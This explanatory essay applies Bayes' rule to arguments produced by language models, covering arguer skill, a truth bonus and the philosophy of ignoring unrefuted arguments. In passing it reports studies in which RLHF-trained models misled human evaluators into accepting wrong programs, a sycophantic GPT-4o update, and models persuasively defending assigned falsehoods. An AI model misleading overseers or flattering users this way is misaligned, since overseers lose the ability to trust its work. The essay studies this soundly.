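# How much to update on arguments from a system that can argue anything

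## When an argument counts as evidence

A large language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a fluent case for almost any conclusion. People use these models to test their opinions and win disagreements, and companies use them to do technical work and explain why it is correct. Even when the facts in such a case are true and the reasoning is sound, the model might have written an equally persuasive case for the opposite conclusion, so it is hard to know how far a reader should change their mind. Probability theory provides an exact way to state this question.

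In *I love to be right*, the newsletter writer Ruben describes how Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, spent four hours in early 2026 improving a blog post with a language model. Karpathy found the result convincing. He then asked the model to argue the opposite, and it demolished the post and convinced him that the opposite was true. The two conclusions contradicted each other, so at least one of the convincing arguments supported something false. His final view may have depended only on which request he made last.

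While writing about this episode, Ruben asked Claude to attack the draft and almost gave in within twenty minutes. One reader commented under the piece that the feeling of being corrected means nothing, because the model would have done the same if the user had said the opposite. That goes too far if the model argues even slightly better for true claims than for false ones, but it does point to the right test, which is to ask what would have happened if the claim had been false.

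The arguer is whoever produces the argument. Here it is usually a language model, and someone may have fixed its side before it looks at any evidence. The judge is the person or model that hears the argument and decides what to believe. Convincingness is how strongly an argument moves a given judge, whether or not its conclusion is true. This becomes a problem when convincingness does not depend on truth. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that a model with its safeguards bypassed was as effective at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it.

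An argument can persuade people for reasons other than its evidence. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, studied 3,051 posts and about 293,000 comments from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a badge to a reply that changes their view. The researchers used a language model to label replies for ten kinds of rhetorical move, then ran a regression to see which moves were associated with badges. Conceding a point had the largest positive coefficient (+0.86), followed by showing empathy (+0.39). Using logic and evidence had a small negative coefficient (−0.16), and challenging the other person's assumptions had a larger negative one (−0.37). These are correlations, and the label for logic covers both good and bad logic. But showing empathy is not evidence for the disputed claim, and a language model can do it when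 arguing for any side.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the theorem that gives the right size for a change of belief. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the judge's odds before an observation, and the posterior odds are the judge's odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

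Suppose a programmer thinks a proposed patch has a 20 percent chance of fixing a fault, so her prior odds are 1 to 4. She runs a test that working patches pass 90 percent of the time and useless ones 30 percent. If the patch passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, the odds become 3 to 4, and her probability rises to about 43 percent.

Suppose that instead of running the test she tells a language model to argue that the patch works, and that its argument would convince her nine times in ten whether the patch works or not. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so her odds stay at 1 to 4. If the model convinced her nine times in ten for working patches and eight times in ten for useless ones, the ratio would be 1.125, and she should raise her probability from 20 percent to 22. The calculation does not depend on how strong the argument feels.

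The same arithmetic applies to good writing now that language models can produce it. The Argument's *Who is arguing for?* responds to the Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal, who had grown cynical about debate because a model can make a cogent-sounding case for virtually any position. It accepts that the quality of writing used to track the quality of the thinking behind it, and that AI has broken that link. Someone who had thought a matter through used to be much more likely to write a polished essay than someone who hadn't, and is now only slightly more likely to, if at all.

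The Argument is nevertheless optimistic that once everyone's prose is polished, audiences will have to compare the arguments themselves, each against its strongest rival. A reader reasonably objected in the comments that smooth prose makes flaws harder to find. Losing polish as a signal does little harm if judges can still read the other signals, but if the reader is right, polish hides those too.

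Under Bayes' rule, the average probability a judge expects to hold after any observation must also equal the probability she holds before it. Suppose the programmer is about to run her test. The patch will pass with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42 percent, and a pass would raise her probability to 43 percent. It will fail with probability 58 percent, and a failure would lower her probability to about 3 percent. Weighted by the chance of each result, these average 20 percent, which is where she started. A fall is more likely than a rise here, but the rise would be larger by enough to balance it.

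A judge who is sure that tomorrow's argument will leave her more confident has made a mistake somewhere. She can raise her confidence today if the argument will be good evidence, and otherwise she shouldn't raise it tomorrow. A reader is in the same position if she knows from experience that cases written to order by a skilled arguer leave her more confident.

A valid argument can count as evidence even when the judge knew a strong one was coming, because she didn't know what it would contain. The contents may turn out stronger or weaker than she expected, and she should update only on that difference. This is also why reading the same argument a second time adds so little.

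### Testimony, facts and reasoning

The analysis so far treats "the argument convinced me" as the whole observation. A real argument also includes the arguer's assertion that the claim is true, facts the judge did not have, and reasoning from facts the judge already had. These can differ widely in evidential weight, even within one paragraph.

An arguer's word is testimony, and it is often reasonable to accept it. As ploeh blog's *Appeal to aithority* (2025) points out, nobody can build their own Large Hadron Collider, so at some point everyone accepts what experts assert. Their assertions are evidence because they would probably have said something else if the facts had been different. A model instructed to argue one side would have asserted the claim whether or not it was true, so its assertion has a likelihood ratio of 1.

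When a user asks an open question, the system's answer can count as testimony, though the wording of the question may reveal the answer the user hopes for. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the writer Ben Stolovitz, who refuses to treat ChatGPT as a credible expert because he finds that it "readily agrees with any premise you hand it" and supplies citations. Disclaimers may not help much. The ploeh blog describes people who say that it is "just an AI" and then present the model's case anyway, so the discussion still starts from its answer.

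Facts are more robust evidence than arguments. If a model instructed to defend a patch mentions that an earlier version failed on leap years, and the programmer checks and finds this true, she has learned something about the patch that doesn't depend on the model's motives. Stolovitz uses language models in roughly this way, to find sources that an initial search missed. He still distrusts the results, because there is enough material in the world to support almost any position in good faith, so even a set of true facts may be one-sided.

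How much a fact should move someone also depends on what else that person believes, so the same fact can have different likelihood ratios for different people. Freeborn and colleagues cite the 2018 Senate testimony of Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh. Before the hearing, 42 percent of Americans in one poll were unsure whom to believe. Days after the public watched it, 22 percent were unsure, while 73 percent of Democrats believed Ford and 74 percent of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. Partisanship probably explains much of this, but Freeborn and colleagues also cite formal work showing that fully rational people can disagree more after seeing the same evidence if they start with different background beliefs.

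Freeborn and colleagues report a point from the philosopher Thomas Kelly about disagreement between equally competent people: if I already have the evidence behind your judgment, treating your judgment as further evidence may count the same evidence twice. Other philosophers reply that a peer's opinion deserves its own weight because I can use it to check whether I have read the evidence correctly. This dispute does not arise when someone else assigned the arguer's side, because the conclusion is then not the arguer's opinion, so there are only the facts and the reasoning to weigh.

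### What reasoning adds to facts already known

Reasoning is puzzling as evidence because standard probability theory describes an ideal reasoner who already sees every logical consequence of what they know. Such a reasoner learns nothing from an argument based on familiar facts. They have already taken its conclusion into account, and observing something they were already certain of doesn't change their beliefs.

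*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012; first published in 1967) takes up a puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which someone must bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from the definition of π, so the theory of personal probability requires the bettor to give the right digit a probability of 1 and each of the other nine a probability of 0. In practice that means computing the digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize. Any sensible person who has not done the computation gives each digit a probability of one in ten, which the theory counts as an error.

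Hacking proposed loosening the theory. A person can know one thing and know that it implies another, yet not know the second because they have never put the two together. On Hacking's account, anything a person does not yet know to be false remains possible for them, so a calculation can change their probabilities just as an experiment can. Someone who works out that the digit is 7 raises their probability for 7 from one in ten to near certainty without observing anything new about the world.

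By 1915, astronomers had known for over fifty years that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. That year Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. But the shift already had a probability close to 1, so conditioning on it would barely change their confidence in the theory. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this problem against Bayesians, and Jeffrey, himself a Bayesian, calls it the really troubling one of Glymour's objections. Jeffrey favours Daniel Garber's solution, which is that physicists learned in 1915 that the theory implies the shift. A reasoner with limited powers can be uncertain about such an implication and then discover it.

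An argument made entirely of familiar facts can therefore be evidence for a real person, but it can also mislead them in ways it could not mislead an ideal reasoner. The ideal reasoner sees all the consequences of the facts, including those that favour the other side, while a real person sees mainly the ones the arguer has chosen to draw. Real people also miss errors. When a person follows the steps and finds no flaw, how much that should count depends on how often the same person would find no flaw in an argument for something false. This almost never happens with a three-line proof in arithmetic, but it may happen most of the time with a long essay on economic policy.

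A convincing argument also doesn't show that the arguer understands the reasoning. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* describes informal debates in which language models swayed both their human opponents and the audience, yet could not show that they understood how good an argument was or whether it had supporting premises. Later models may do better on such tests, but an arguer that understands which side is right can still follow an instruction to defend the wrong one.

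### The user and the overseer

Both users and overseers of AI systems face these questions. A user wants to know what to believe about a diet, a lawsuit or a blog post. An overseer must decide whether to accept or reward the work of an AI system that is often better at the task than the overseer.

Users usually handle one question at a time and face the consequences of a mistake themselves. Few can repeat an experiment or audit a calculation, but they can look up a source, ask the model to argue the opposite case, wait before deciding, or stay undecided. Their particular weakness is that they often want a certain answer, and their wording may reveal it to the model.

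An overseer can rarely stay undecided, because the work either goes ahead or does not, and there may be a great deal of it. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, merged about 2,500 changes a day into its code in May 2026, according to figures Willison (2026) quotes. By September it was merging over 30,000 a day, or about 21 a minute around the clock. If 99% of those changes were sound, it would still merge about 300 faulty ones a day.

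Unlike a user, the overseer can run tests, inspect records of what the system did, set the same task many times, and count how often a confident explanation accompanied bad work. The explanation alone is weak evidence, because a model that has to justify its own work is arguing for a side chosen in advance.

The overseer's verdicts can also change the arguer. If training rewards a model for work the overseer accepts, the model learns to produce whatever the overseer will accept, which may not be correct. OpenAI had a mild version of this problem in 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew. According to Willison (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's responses had become overly supportive but disingenuous.

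The two judges may need different amounts of evidence for the same claim. Suppose an overseer puts the odds that a code change is sound at 9 to 1, and a bad change does fifty times as much harm as a good one does good. Accepting the change makes sense only at odds better than 50 to 1, so the overseer needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above about 5.6. A persuasive explanation that the model could produce for 90 percent of sound changes and 80 percent of faulty ones raises the odds to only about 10 to 1. If the change passes a test that 95 percent of sound changes and 10 percent of faulty ones pass, the odds rise to about 86 to 1. A user who only wants to know whether the change is probably fine can stop at 9 to 1, without reading any argument.

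## What it is worth to find an argument convincing

Being convinced by an argument is an observation with its own likelihood ratio, like seeing a patch pass a test. The programmer in the earlier example knew how often arguments for working patches would convince her, and how often arguments for useless ones would. A real judge has to estimate both probabilities, and the ratio depends heavily on how hard it is to argue convincingly for something false.

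### The hired arguer

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* (2007) describes an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Some signs help to indicate which box it is, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds, but none is fully reliable. A clever arguer offers to work for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B outbids the other. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and leaves out the signs that favour A.

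In Yudkowsky's example, the bidding determined the sentence at the bottom of the sheet, so the arguer would have written the same sentence if the diamond had been in box A. A judge can therefore learn from the sentence who paid more, and nothing the arguer adds above it can change that. Someone curious who lists all the signs first, and only then writes that box B has an 85 percent chance of containing the diamond, may produce a similar-looking sheet, but different signs would have led that person to a different number.

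In a short reply, *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) points out that the judge sees whether the arguer managed to make a convincing case, as well as which conclusion the arguer picked. For many false claims, an arguer with ordinary resources can't make a convincing case. If it is usually easy to make one for something false, dkl9 says, then "you're convinced by the wrong things".

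The two positions are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. The bottom line is worthless if something unrelated to the truth chose the side, but the judge's conviction is also worthless only if a convincing sheet is equally easy to write for either box. The reply holds only if false claims are harder to defend to this judge's standard, which depends heavily on the phrase "ordinary resources", since it describes an arguer who often fails.

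Some falsehoods are hard even for a capable arguer to defend. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for assigned answers to reasoning questions. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. Models told to argue for day 5 conceded in 54 percent of conversations. But 11 of the 30 questions produced no concessions, so some falsehoods are much easier to defend than others.

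*Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (Scott Alexander, Slate Star Codex, 2017) calls a method of persuasion an asymmetric weapon if it works better for the side that is right, as logical debate does under ideal conditions. Documentaries are a symmetric weapon. A health agency can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man whose cancer came from asbestos. If both have good film-makers, both films will probably convince people whatever the facts are. In these terms, dkl9 assumes that arguments are at least slightly asymmetric.

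### A toy model of skill and truth

A toy model with invented numbers shows how the arguer's skill and the truth of the claim combine. Give every argument a quality score:

quality = skill + truth bonus + noise

Skill, written s, is how good this arguer's cases are in general. The truth bonus is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The noise is drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An argument convinces the judge if its quality is above 1.

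When s is 0, arguments for true claims have an average quality of 1, and half of them convince the judge. Arguments for false claims average 0, so they convince her only when they are at least one standard deviation above their average, which happens 16 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio of being convinced is therefore about 3.15, which would raise her probability that a claim is true from 50 to 76 percent.

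| Skill s | Convinces if true | Convinces if false | Ratio if it convinces | Ratio if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 2% | 6.97 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 50% | 16% | 3.15 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 84% | 50% | 1.68 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 98% | 84% | 1.16 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 98% | 1.02 | 0.06 |

As the arguer's skill rises, being convinced becomes weaker evidence for a claim, and failing to be convinced becomes stronger evidence against it. An arguer with a skill of 2 convinces the judge of nearly everything, so if she starts at even odds, she should raise her probability only to 54 percent when it succeeds but lower it to 13 percent when it fails. The title of the reply to Yudkowsky is correct in every row, but "weak" covers ratios from 7 down to 1.02.

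Without the truth bonus, an arguer with a skill of 0 convinces the judge 16 percent of the time whether or not the claim is true, and an arguer with a skill of 2 does so 84 percent of the time. The ratio is 1 at every level of skill, whether the arguer succeeds or fails. So an unskilled arguer is no more informative than a skilled one unless the truth of the claim affects how well it argues.

Being able to write many drafts has much the same effect as skill. Suppose an arguer with a skill of 0 writes ten independent drafts and shows the judge the best one. At least one draft will convince her 99.9 percent of the time if the claim is true and 82 percent of the time if it is false, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. A language model's drafts are not really independent, but they take almost no effort to produce, and a user who keeps asking for a better version until one feels right is selecting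 the most convincing draft in the same way.

Training can also move a model down the table. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that such training raised approval without necessarily raising correctness. On programming tasks, the human evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent, and they accepted more of the wrong programs. When the researchers trained with a more accurate reward, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often. An overseer who rewards whatever convinces her rewards persuasive skill as well as truth, and skill may be easier to produce.

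### Judging an argument against expectation

Part of what the judge loses at high skill is her own doing, because she records only whether the argument cleared a fixed bar. Suppose she can grade its quality, q, and knows the arguer's skill. The likelihood ratio is then the height of the bell curve for true claims at q divided by the height of the curve for false claims, and its logarithm simplifies to

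log likelihood ratio = q − s − ½

Skill matters only through q − s, which is how far the argument exceeds this arguer's usual standard for a false claim. A judge who subtracts the skill correctly learns as much from a brilliant arguer as from a mediocre one. A crude way to do this is to raise her bar from 1 to 3 for an arguer with a skill of 2, which restores the chances of 50 and 16 percent. Suppose true and false claims are equally likely, and she accepts what clears her bar and rejects the rest. She will be right about 69 percent of the time with the best possible bar for this arguer, compared with 57 percent if she keeps the old one.

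The economist Bryan Caplan gave an informal version of this rule in a 2019 post on Econlib. A reader who receives an article supporting a claim should ask whether its evidence is stronger or weaker than expected, and become less confident in the claim if it is weaker. A mediocre case counts more against the claim when the person defending it is more capable. Caplan's example is a very clever acquaintance whose links in support of social justice lowered Caplan's opinion of the movement.

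The rule holds in the toy model with one correction, which is that the break-even quality is s + ½, halfway between this arguer's average for false claims and its average for true ones. The judge expects a quality of s + p, where p is her probability that the claim is true, so the two are equal only when p is 50 percent. Suppose she gives the claim a 10 percent chance and the argument has a quality of s + 0.3. That is better than the s + 0.1 she expected, yet the ratio is 0.82 and she should become less confident. Caplan says that a reader who finds a claim absurd should update towards it whenever the evidence is less awful than expected. In the toy model, the reader should do so only if the argument looks more like this arguer's work for a true claim than for a false one.

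One reader of the post pointed out that the same link would count against a claim if a genius sent it and for the claim if a fool did. The solution is to consider the skill of whoever wrote the argument and treat the sender only as the person who found it. Another reader objected that people almost never make their best case, because what they post online has more to do with status and allies than with persuasion. That is a good reason not to read much into a friend's links, but it applies less to a language model told to argue as strongly as possible. Someone who casually asks a model for a few arguments may still get a case well short of its best, which is little evidence about the claim.

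Caplan also takes an opponent's silence as a sign that they may have run out of arguments, which gives each side a reason never to stop. A language model will produce another reply whenever a user asks for one, so the user can learn only from the quality of its replies, not from the fact that it is still arguing.

*When negative evidence increases confidence* (McKenzie, Lee and Chen, 2002) reports four experiments on how people's confidence changed after they heard both sides of a dispute. A case that weakly supported one side often made people more confident in the other, especially after a strong opening case.

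Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, later tested whether expectations about the speaker explain this effect. They gave 723 people a game in which the player judged whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, averaged more than 5 inches. A contestant who could see all the sticks revealed one of them, and the player knew which verdict the contestant would profit from. Taken alone, a 6-inch stick favours the answer "longer". But if a contestant who wants that answer has no longer stick to show, and lengths are spread evenly, the other four average about 3.5 inches and all five average about 4.

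Before judging, the players said which stick they thought such a contestant would show. Two thirds expected the strongest one. After seeing a weak stick, this group's average belief in the contestant's side was 34.7 on a 100-point scale on which 50 was neutral, so the evidence had backfired. The rest averaged 50.1, so the weak stick had essentially no effect on them. Barnett and colleagues did not assign these expectations at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as attentiveness. Still, many ordinary people evidently can discount for a known motive when the scale of possible evidence is easy to see, as it is with sticks but not with an essay on economic policy.

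The same reasoning applies to critics. *The failure of counter-arguments argument*, a post about the case for AI risk, attributes 30 percent of that case's strength to the argument itself and 70 percent to the failure of attempts to rebut it. It adds that an argument's failure to convince experts counts against it, provided they have considered it properly. Someone can use this reasoning by asking a language model to attack a belief they hold. In the toy model, if an arguer with a skill of 2 fails to convince them that the belief is false, the ratio is about 7 to 1 in the belief's favour. But most such attacks will succeed, and a success should change their confidence very little. The figure also assumes that they would have accepted a good argument, and people attached to a belief often don't.

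### When the judge does not know the skill

All of this requires the judge to know how good the arguer is. Suppose instead that her estimate of its skill is itself a bell curve, with average m and standard deviation t. The average quality still differs by 1 between true and false claims, but the variance around each average is now 1 + t², because her uncertainty about skill adds to the noise. The formula becomes

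log likelihood ratio = (q − m − ½) / (1 + t²)

If an argument is 2.5 points better than the m she would expect for a false claim, the ratio is 7.4 when she knows the arguer's skill exactly. It falls to 2.7 when t is 1 and to 1.5 when t is 2. The argument still exceeds her expectation by the same amount, but she can no longer tell whether that is because the claim is true or because the arguer is better than she thought. When t is 2, she should attribute about four fifths of the difference to skill. Uncertainty about skill weakens Caplan's rule in the same way, since a poor case may only mean that the arguer is worse than its reputation.

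*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes a similar effect in signalling. In its model, people differ both in how they would naturally act and in how easily they can game a measure. As the stakes rise or the measure becomes easier to manipulate, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about how they would naturally act. This would happen with exam scores if candidates differed widely in how much coaching they could buy.

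Most people have learned what a good argument looks like from other people, and that experience may mislead them about language models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders on ten British policy questions. The humans included the winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers made 318 estimates of individual persuasiveness, covering 275 people, and none exceeded the estimate for AI. The most persuasive human, a debater who had practised against the AI, moved opinions by 9.9 percentage points, 4 points less than the AI did. The questions had no answer key, so the experiment measured persuasive skill but did not test for a truth bonus.

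A judge who assumes the wrong average can badly misjudge arguments. If she assumes a skill of 0 and the real figure is 2, every ratio she calculates will be too high by a factor of 7.4. A typical argument for a false claim will have a quality of 2, and she will treat it as evidence of 4.5 to 1 in favour of the claim. The correct ratio is 0.61, so she should have become less confident.

Some of the adjustment may be simple, because a large part of what the judge has to subtract is the volume of text, which she can at least see. The AI in these conversations wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the debaters who had practised against it.

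She can also cancel out the model's skill by asking it for its best case on each side and comparing the two. In the toy model, the case for a claim is on average one point better than the case against it if the claim is true, and one point worse if it is false. The log likelihood ratio equals the difference in quality between the two cases, however skilled the arguer is. When Karpathy's model improved his post and then argued against it, both cases convinced him. If they were about equally good, the likelihood ratio was close to 1, and he should have ended up about as confident as he was at the start.

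Comparing a model's arguments for and against a claim works only if the model is equally good at arguing both sides, and safety training can prevent that. In tests by Costello and colleagues, at least one model refused most requests to promote conspiracy theories, so comparing its arguments for and against one would partly reflect its developer's policy.

### When the truth bonus shrinks

The toy model assumes that the truth bonus stays at 1 however skilled the arguer becomes, but it may not. If the bonus has some other size b, and the judge knows the skill, the log likelihood ratio is b × (q − s − b/2). An argument 2 points above s has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 when the bonus is 1 and 1.6 when the bonus is 0.25. At even odds, the same reduction in the bonus lowers the ideal judge's accuracy from 69 percent to 55 percent. She can correct for skill by raising her standards, but this can't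 make up for the information the arguments lose when the bonus shrinks.

The bonus might well shrink as arguers improve. Weak arguers give false claims away by contradicting themselves or making errors the judge can recognize, and better ones learn to avoid this. Conceding also gives a false claim away. Jones and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 conceded in 4.6 percent of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer, while GPT-5 never conceded on the same set of questions. The bonus could also grow in some subjects. In mathematics, a more skilled arguer is more likely to find a proof of a true statement, but no amount of skill will produce a valid proof of a false one.

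Their comparison of GPT-5 with human persuaders allows a rough check. Humans convinced people 65 percent of the time when their assigned answer was true and 33 percent when it was false, a ratio of about 2. For GPT-5 the figures were 78 and 63 percent, a ratio of about 1.2. In the toy model, these figures imply a truth bonus of about 0.8 for humans and 0.4 for GPT-5. If GPT-5 had combined its greater skill with the human bonus, it would have convinced people of true answers about 88 percent of the time. Taken at face value, the results suggest that GPT-5 had more skill and a smaller bonus. But the difference between its truth advantage and the human one was not statistically significant, so the smaller bonus could be due to chance.

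In the conspiracy experiments of Costello and colleagues, models promoted conspiracy theories as successfully as they debunked them, which would put the bonus near zero for that subject and those models. A judge who believes she is in that position gains nothing by weighing the argument more carefully. She would do just as well to ignore it, a policy Alexander has defended for some subjects.

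## Keeping a belief against an argument you cannot fault

Someone who checks every step of an argument against one of their beliefs and finds nothing wrong may feel obliged to become less confident in that belief. John Stuart Mill went further in 1859, holding that a person who cannot refute the reasons on the other side has no ground for preferring either opinion and should suspend judgment. This rule is hard to follow when a language model can produce, on request, an argument against almost any belief that most readers cannot refute.

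### Epistemic learned helplessness

Scott Alexander defends the opposite policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on Slate Star Codex. When he was young he read pseudohistory, including Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which seemed so obviously correct that he could barely be bothered to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals and could not believe he had been so foolish. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he went back and forth for several more rounds.

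Alexander got free of Velikovsky's arguments by reading other cranks, some of them almost as persuasive. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and others to a lost Ice Age civilization or a meteor strike. These theories could not all be right, yet all had seemed practically proven, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. Because he did not want to spend thirty years studying it, he decided to accept what professors of archaeology say and to let no argument change his mind, however good it sounds.

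Alexander calls this the correct Bayesian response. If false arguments convince him as easily as true ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1 and his prior should stay where it was. Reading several cranks let him roughly estimate that ratio, which he could not have done by reading Velikovsky alone. If four incompatible theories all convince a reader, at least three of them are false. A user can run the same test by asking a language model to argue for several incompatible answers to a question and counting how many seem right.

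Alexander mostly trusts his own reasoning and applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks less educated people need it more widely, because a smooth talker could otherwise argue them into anything, and that they are right to reject whatever sounds weird. But he concedes that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird. He also thinks that people who never learn to ignore arguments are more likely to become terrorists or Velikovskians, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong.

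He gives medicine as his example of the policy working well. Responsible doctors ignore exciting new studies, however plausible, until other researchers have repeated and reviewed them. They can safely wait because they rely on other researchers and institutions to evaluate the results.

### Fantl's argument

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), reaches a similar conclusion for people who start out knowing that they are right. On his definition, being open-minded towards an argument requires a willingness to become significantly less confident after spending time on it, finding each step compelling and failing to locate a flaw. It also requires following reasonable rules of discussion and not letting emotions set one against the argument. Someone who listens politely but would never become less confident is closed-minded on this definition.

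Fantl calls an argument "apparently flawless" for a person who finds every step compelling and has, at most, a vague hunch about what is wrong. Knowledge clearly survives some of these arguments. Many people can't explain the mistake in Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, or in a trick proof that 1 equals 0, but they still know that things move and that 1 is not 0. Fantl extends this to controversial subjects in four steps:

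1. If someone without special training knows a controversial claim, there could easily be an argument against it that they would find apparently flawless.
2. If there could easily be such an argument, then meeting one will sometimes make no difference to whether they know the claim.
3. People without special training do know some controversial claims.
4. Therefore, they sometimes still know such a claim after meeting an argument against it that they cannot fault.

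Fantl calls step 1 the Principle of Modesty. Clever people want to win controversial disputes, and some of their arguments will use methods that an outsider cannot evaluate. Language models make this step even more plausible, because anyone can now ask one for such an argument.

Step 2 depends on the person learning little from hearing the argument. When they knew the claim, they also knew there might well be a clever case against it, and now they have found one. Fantl compares them to Sam in *The Lord of the Rings*, who wants to go home when a magic mirror shows him trouble there. Galadriel reminds him that he didn't want to go home before he looked, though he already knew there might be trouble.

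Step 3 is harder to establish in general. Fantl argues that a person can have very strong evidence despite disagreement, and that even philosophers who give disagreement great weight look for ways to avoid suspending judgment on every disputed question. He largely leaves the question of which controversial claims people know to the rest of epistemology.

Fantl also puts the argument in terms of Bayes' rule, by asking how likely a reader is to find an argument flawless if its conclusion is false. Suppose a layperson is 98 percent sure that vaccines do not cause autism, and reads a statistical argument that they do. She would find such an argument flawless 60 percent of the time if its conclusion were false and 70 percent of the time if it were true. Her confidence should fall only to 97.7 percent. A statistician who also started at 98 percent, but who would find flawless only 5 percent of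 arguments with false conclusions and 90 percent of those with true ones, should fall to 73 percent. The layperson's ignorance protects her belief, an effect Fantl calls the epistemic efficacy of amateurism. The statistician will seldom need to update this much, because she finds a flaw in 95 percent of arguments with false conclusions.

Finding a flaw can be weak evidence too. As Fantl points out, people tend to see flaws in arguments against their own views whether or not the flaws are there.

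The layperson has also seen the statistics themselves, which one might count as evidence beyond her failure to fault them. Fantl answers with an example from the philosopher David Christensen. Someone solves a logic puzzle and then learns that they have taken a drug that makes 80 percent of people get such puzzles wrong. They should lose confidence in their solution even if they are immune and it is correct, because they have reason to distrust their assessment of it. The layperson has similar reason to distrust her assessment of the statistics. She can still rely on grounds she is able to judge. Most people cannot evaluate climate data, for example, but they can recognize that climate scientists agree.

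People who lack the expertise to assess evidence against a belief can still lose knowledge because of it. In a case that Fantl adapts from Todd Dilling, a surgeon tells a patient that a bone in their wrist is broken. The patient's employer sends them to the company doctor, and on the doctor's desk they see their X-ray with the note "No visible fracture." They can't see a fracture either. They have no skill in reading X-rays, but they no longer know that the bone is broken, because they would not have expected such an X-ray if it were. If they had been certain beforehand that the company doctor would produce something to convince a layperson that the bone was fine, the X-ray would give them little reason to change their mind. The same applies to an argument from a language model instructed to argue against a belief, because the model can be expected to produce something convincing whether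 or not the belief is true.

### The dogmatism paradox

If knowing a claim is true can justify ignoring one argument against it, it might seem to justify ignoring all of them. Saul Kripke raised this problem in a 1972 lecture, and Gilbert Harman published a version the following year. If I know something is true, I know that any evidence against it is misleading. I should disregard evidence I know is misleading, so once I know something, I can disregard all future evidence against it.

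The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates the absurdity with someone who knows that their car is in the parking lot. A reliable colleague reports that a tow truck has taken away a car just like it. By Kripke's reasoning, the owner can dismiss the report as misleading, then a phone call from the towing company, and then their own failure to see the car when they look for it.

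Harman answers that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Before the report, the owner knew where the car was, and so knew that any contrary evidence would be misleading. After hearing it, they no longer know where the car is, and so no longer know that the report is misleading. Fantl accepts this but thinks it applies mainly to surprising evidence. A reliable colleague would be unlikely to report a towing if the car were still there, whereas a persuasive essay against vaccines is likely to exist whether or not vaccines are safe.

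Harman's answer does not work against a dogmatist who avoids the evidence before it arrives. For Borges (2015), in *On synchronic dogmatism*, the central question is whether a person may resolve now to disregard whatever evidence comes later. This looks sensible for someone who has checked the fair price of a used car and is about to meet a salesperson, but ridiculous for someone who knows that their bicycle is in the backyard and resolves to ignore their neighbour, their wife and the police if they call to say they have found it across town. Borges argues that knowing a claim is not enough to justify either resolution, and that the person would at least have to know that they know it.

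The resolution about the salesperson is probably attractive because the buyer knows the salesperson would praise the car at any price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example, in which an auditor can ignore a list of facts because the auditor already had evidence that it would be biased. The auditor doesn't need the truism that all evidence against a truth is misleading. Similarly, Alexander ignores arguments about ancient history because he has learned how easily they fool him, and he would have that reason even if he were unsure that the professors were right.

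A dogmatist can also go wrong by ignoring evidence too weak to destroy knowledge. In the vaccine example, each argument the layperson cannot fault has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 6, which is close enough to 1 that she might ignore it. But twenty independent arguments of that strength would lower her confidence from 98 percent to 69 percent. Twenty essays from the same language model would lower it much less, because whatever makes her miss the flaw in one will probably make her miss it in the others.

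### Objections to relying on ignorance

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne suggests that open-mindedness is a willingness to keep thinking about an argument without deciding in advance whether to be persuaded. Fantl replies that someone could study Zeno's arguments for a lifetime without ever worrying that motion might be unreal, and would not be open-minded about them. He adds that a person who has not decided whether to be persuaded is already willing to be, just as someone who says that whether they would rob a bank depends on the details is already willing to rob one. The dispute is partly about what "open-minded" means. Both philosophers allow that a person can keep examining an argument without becoming less confident, so a person can keep a belief and still look for the flaw in the argument against it.

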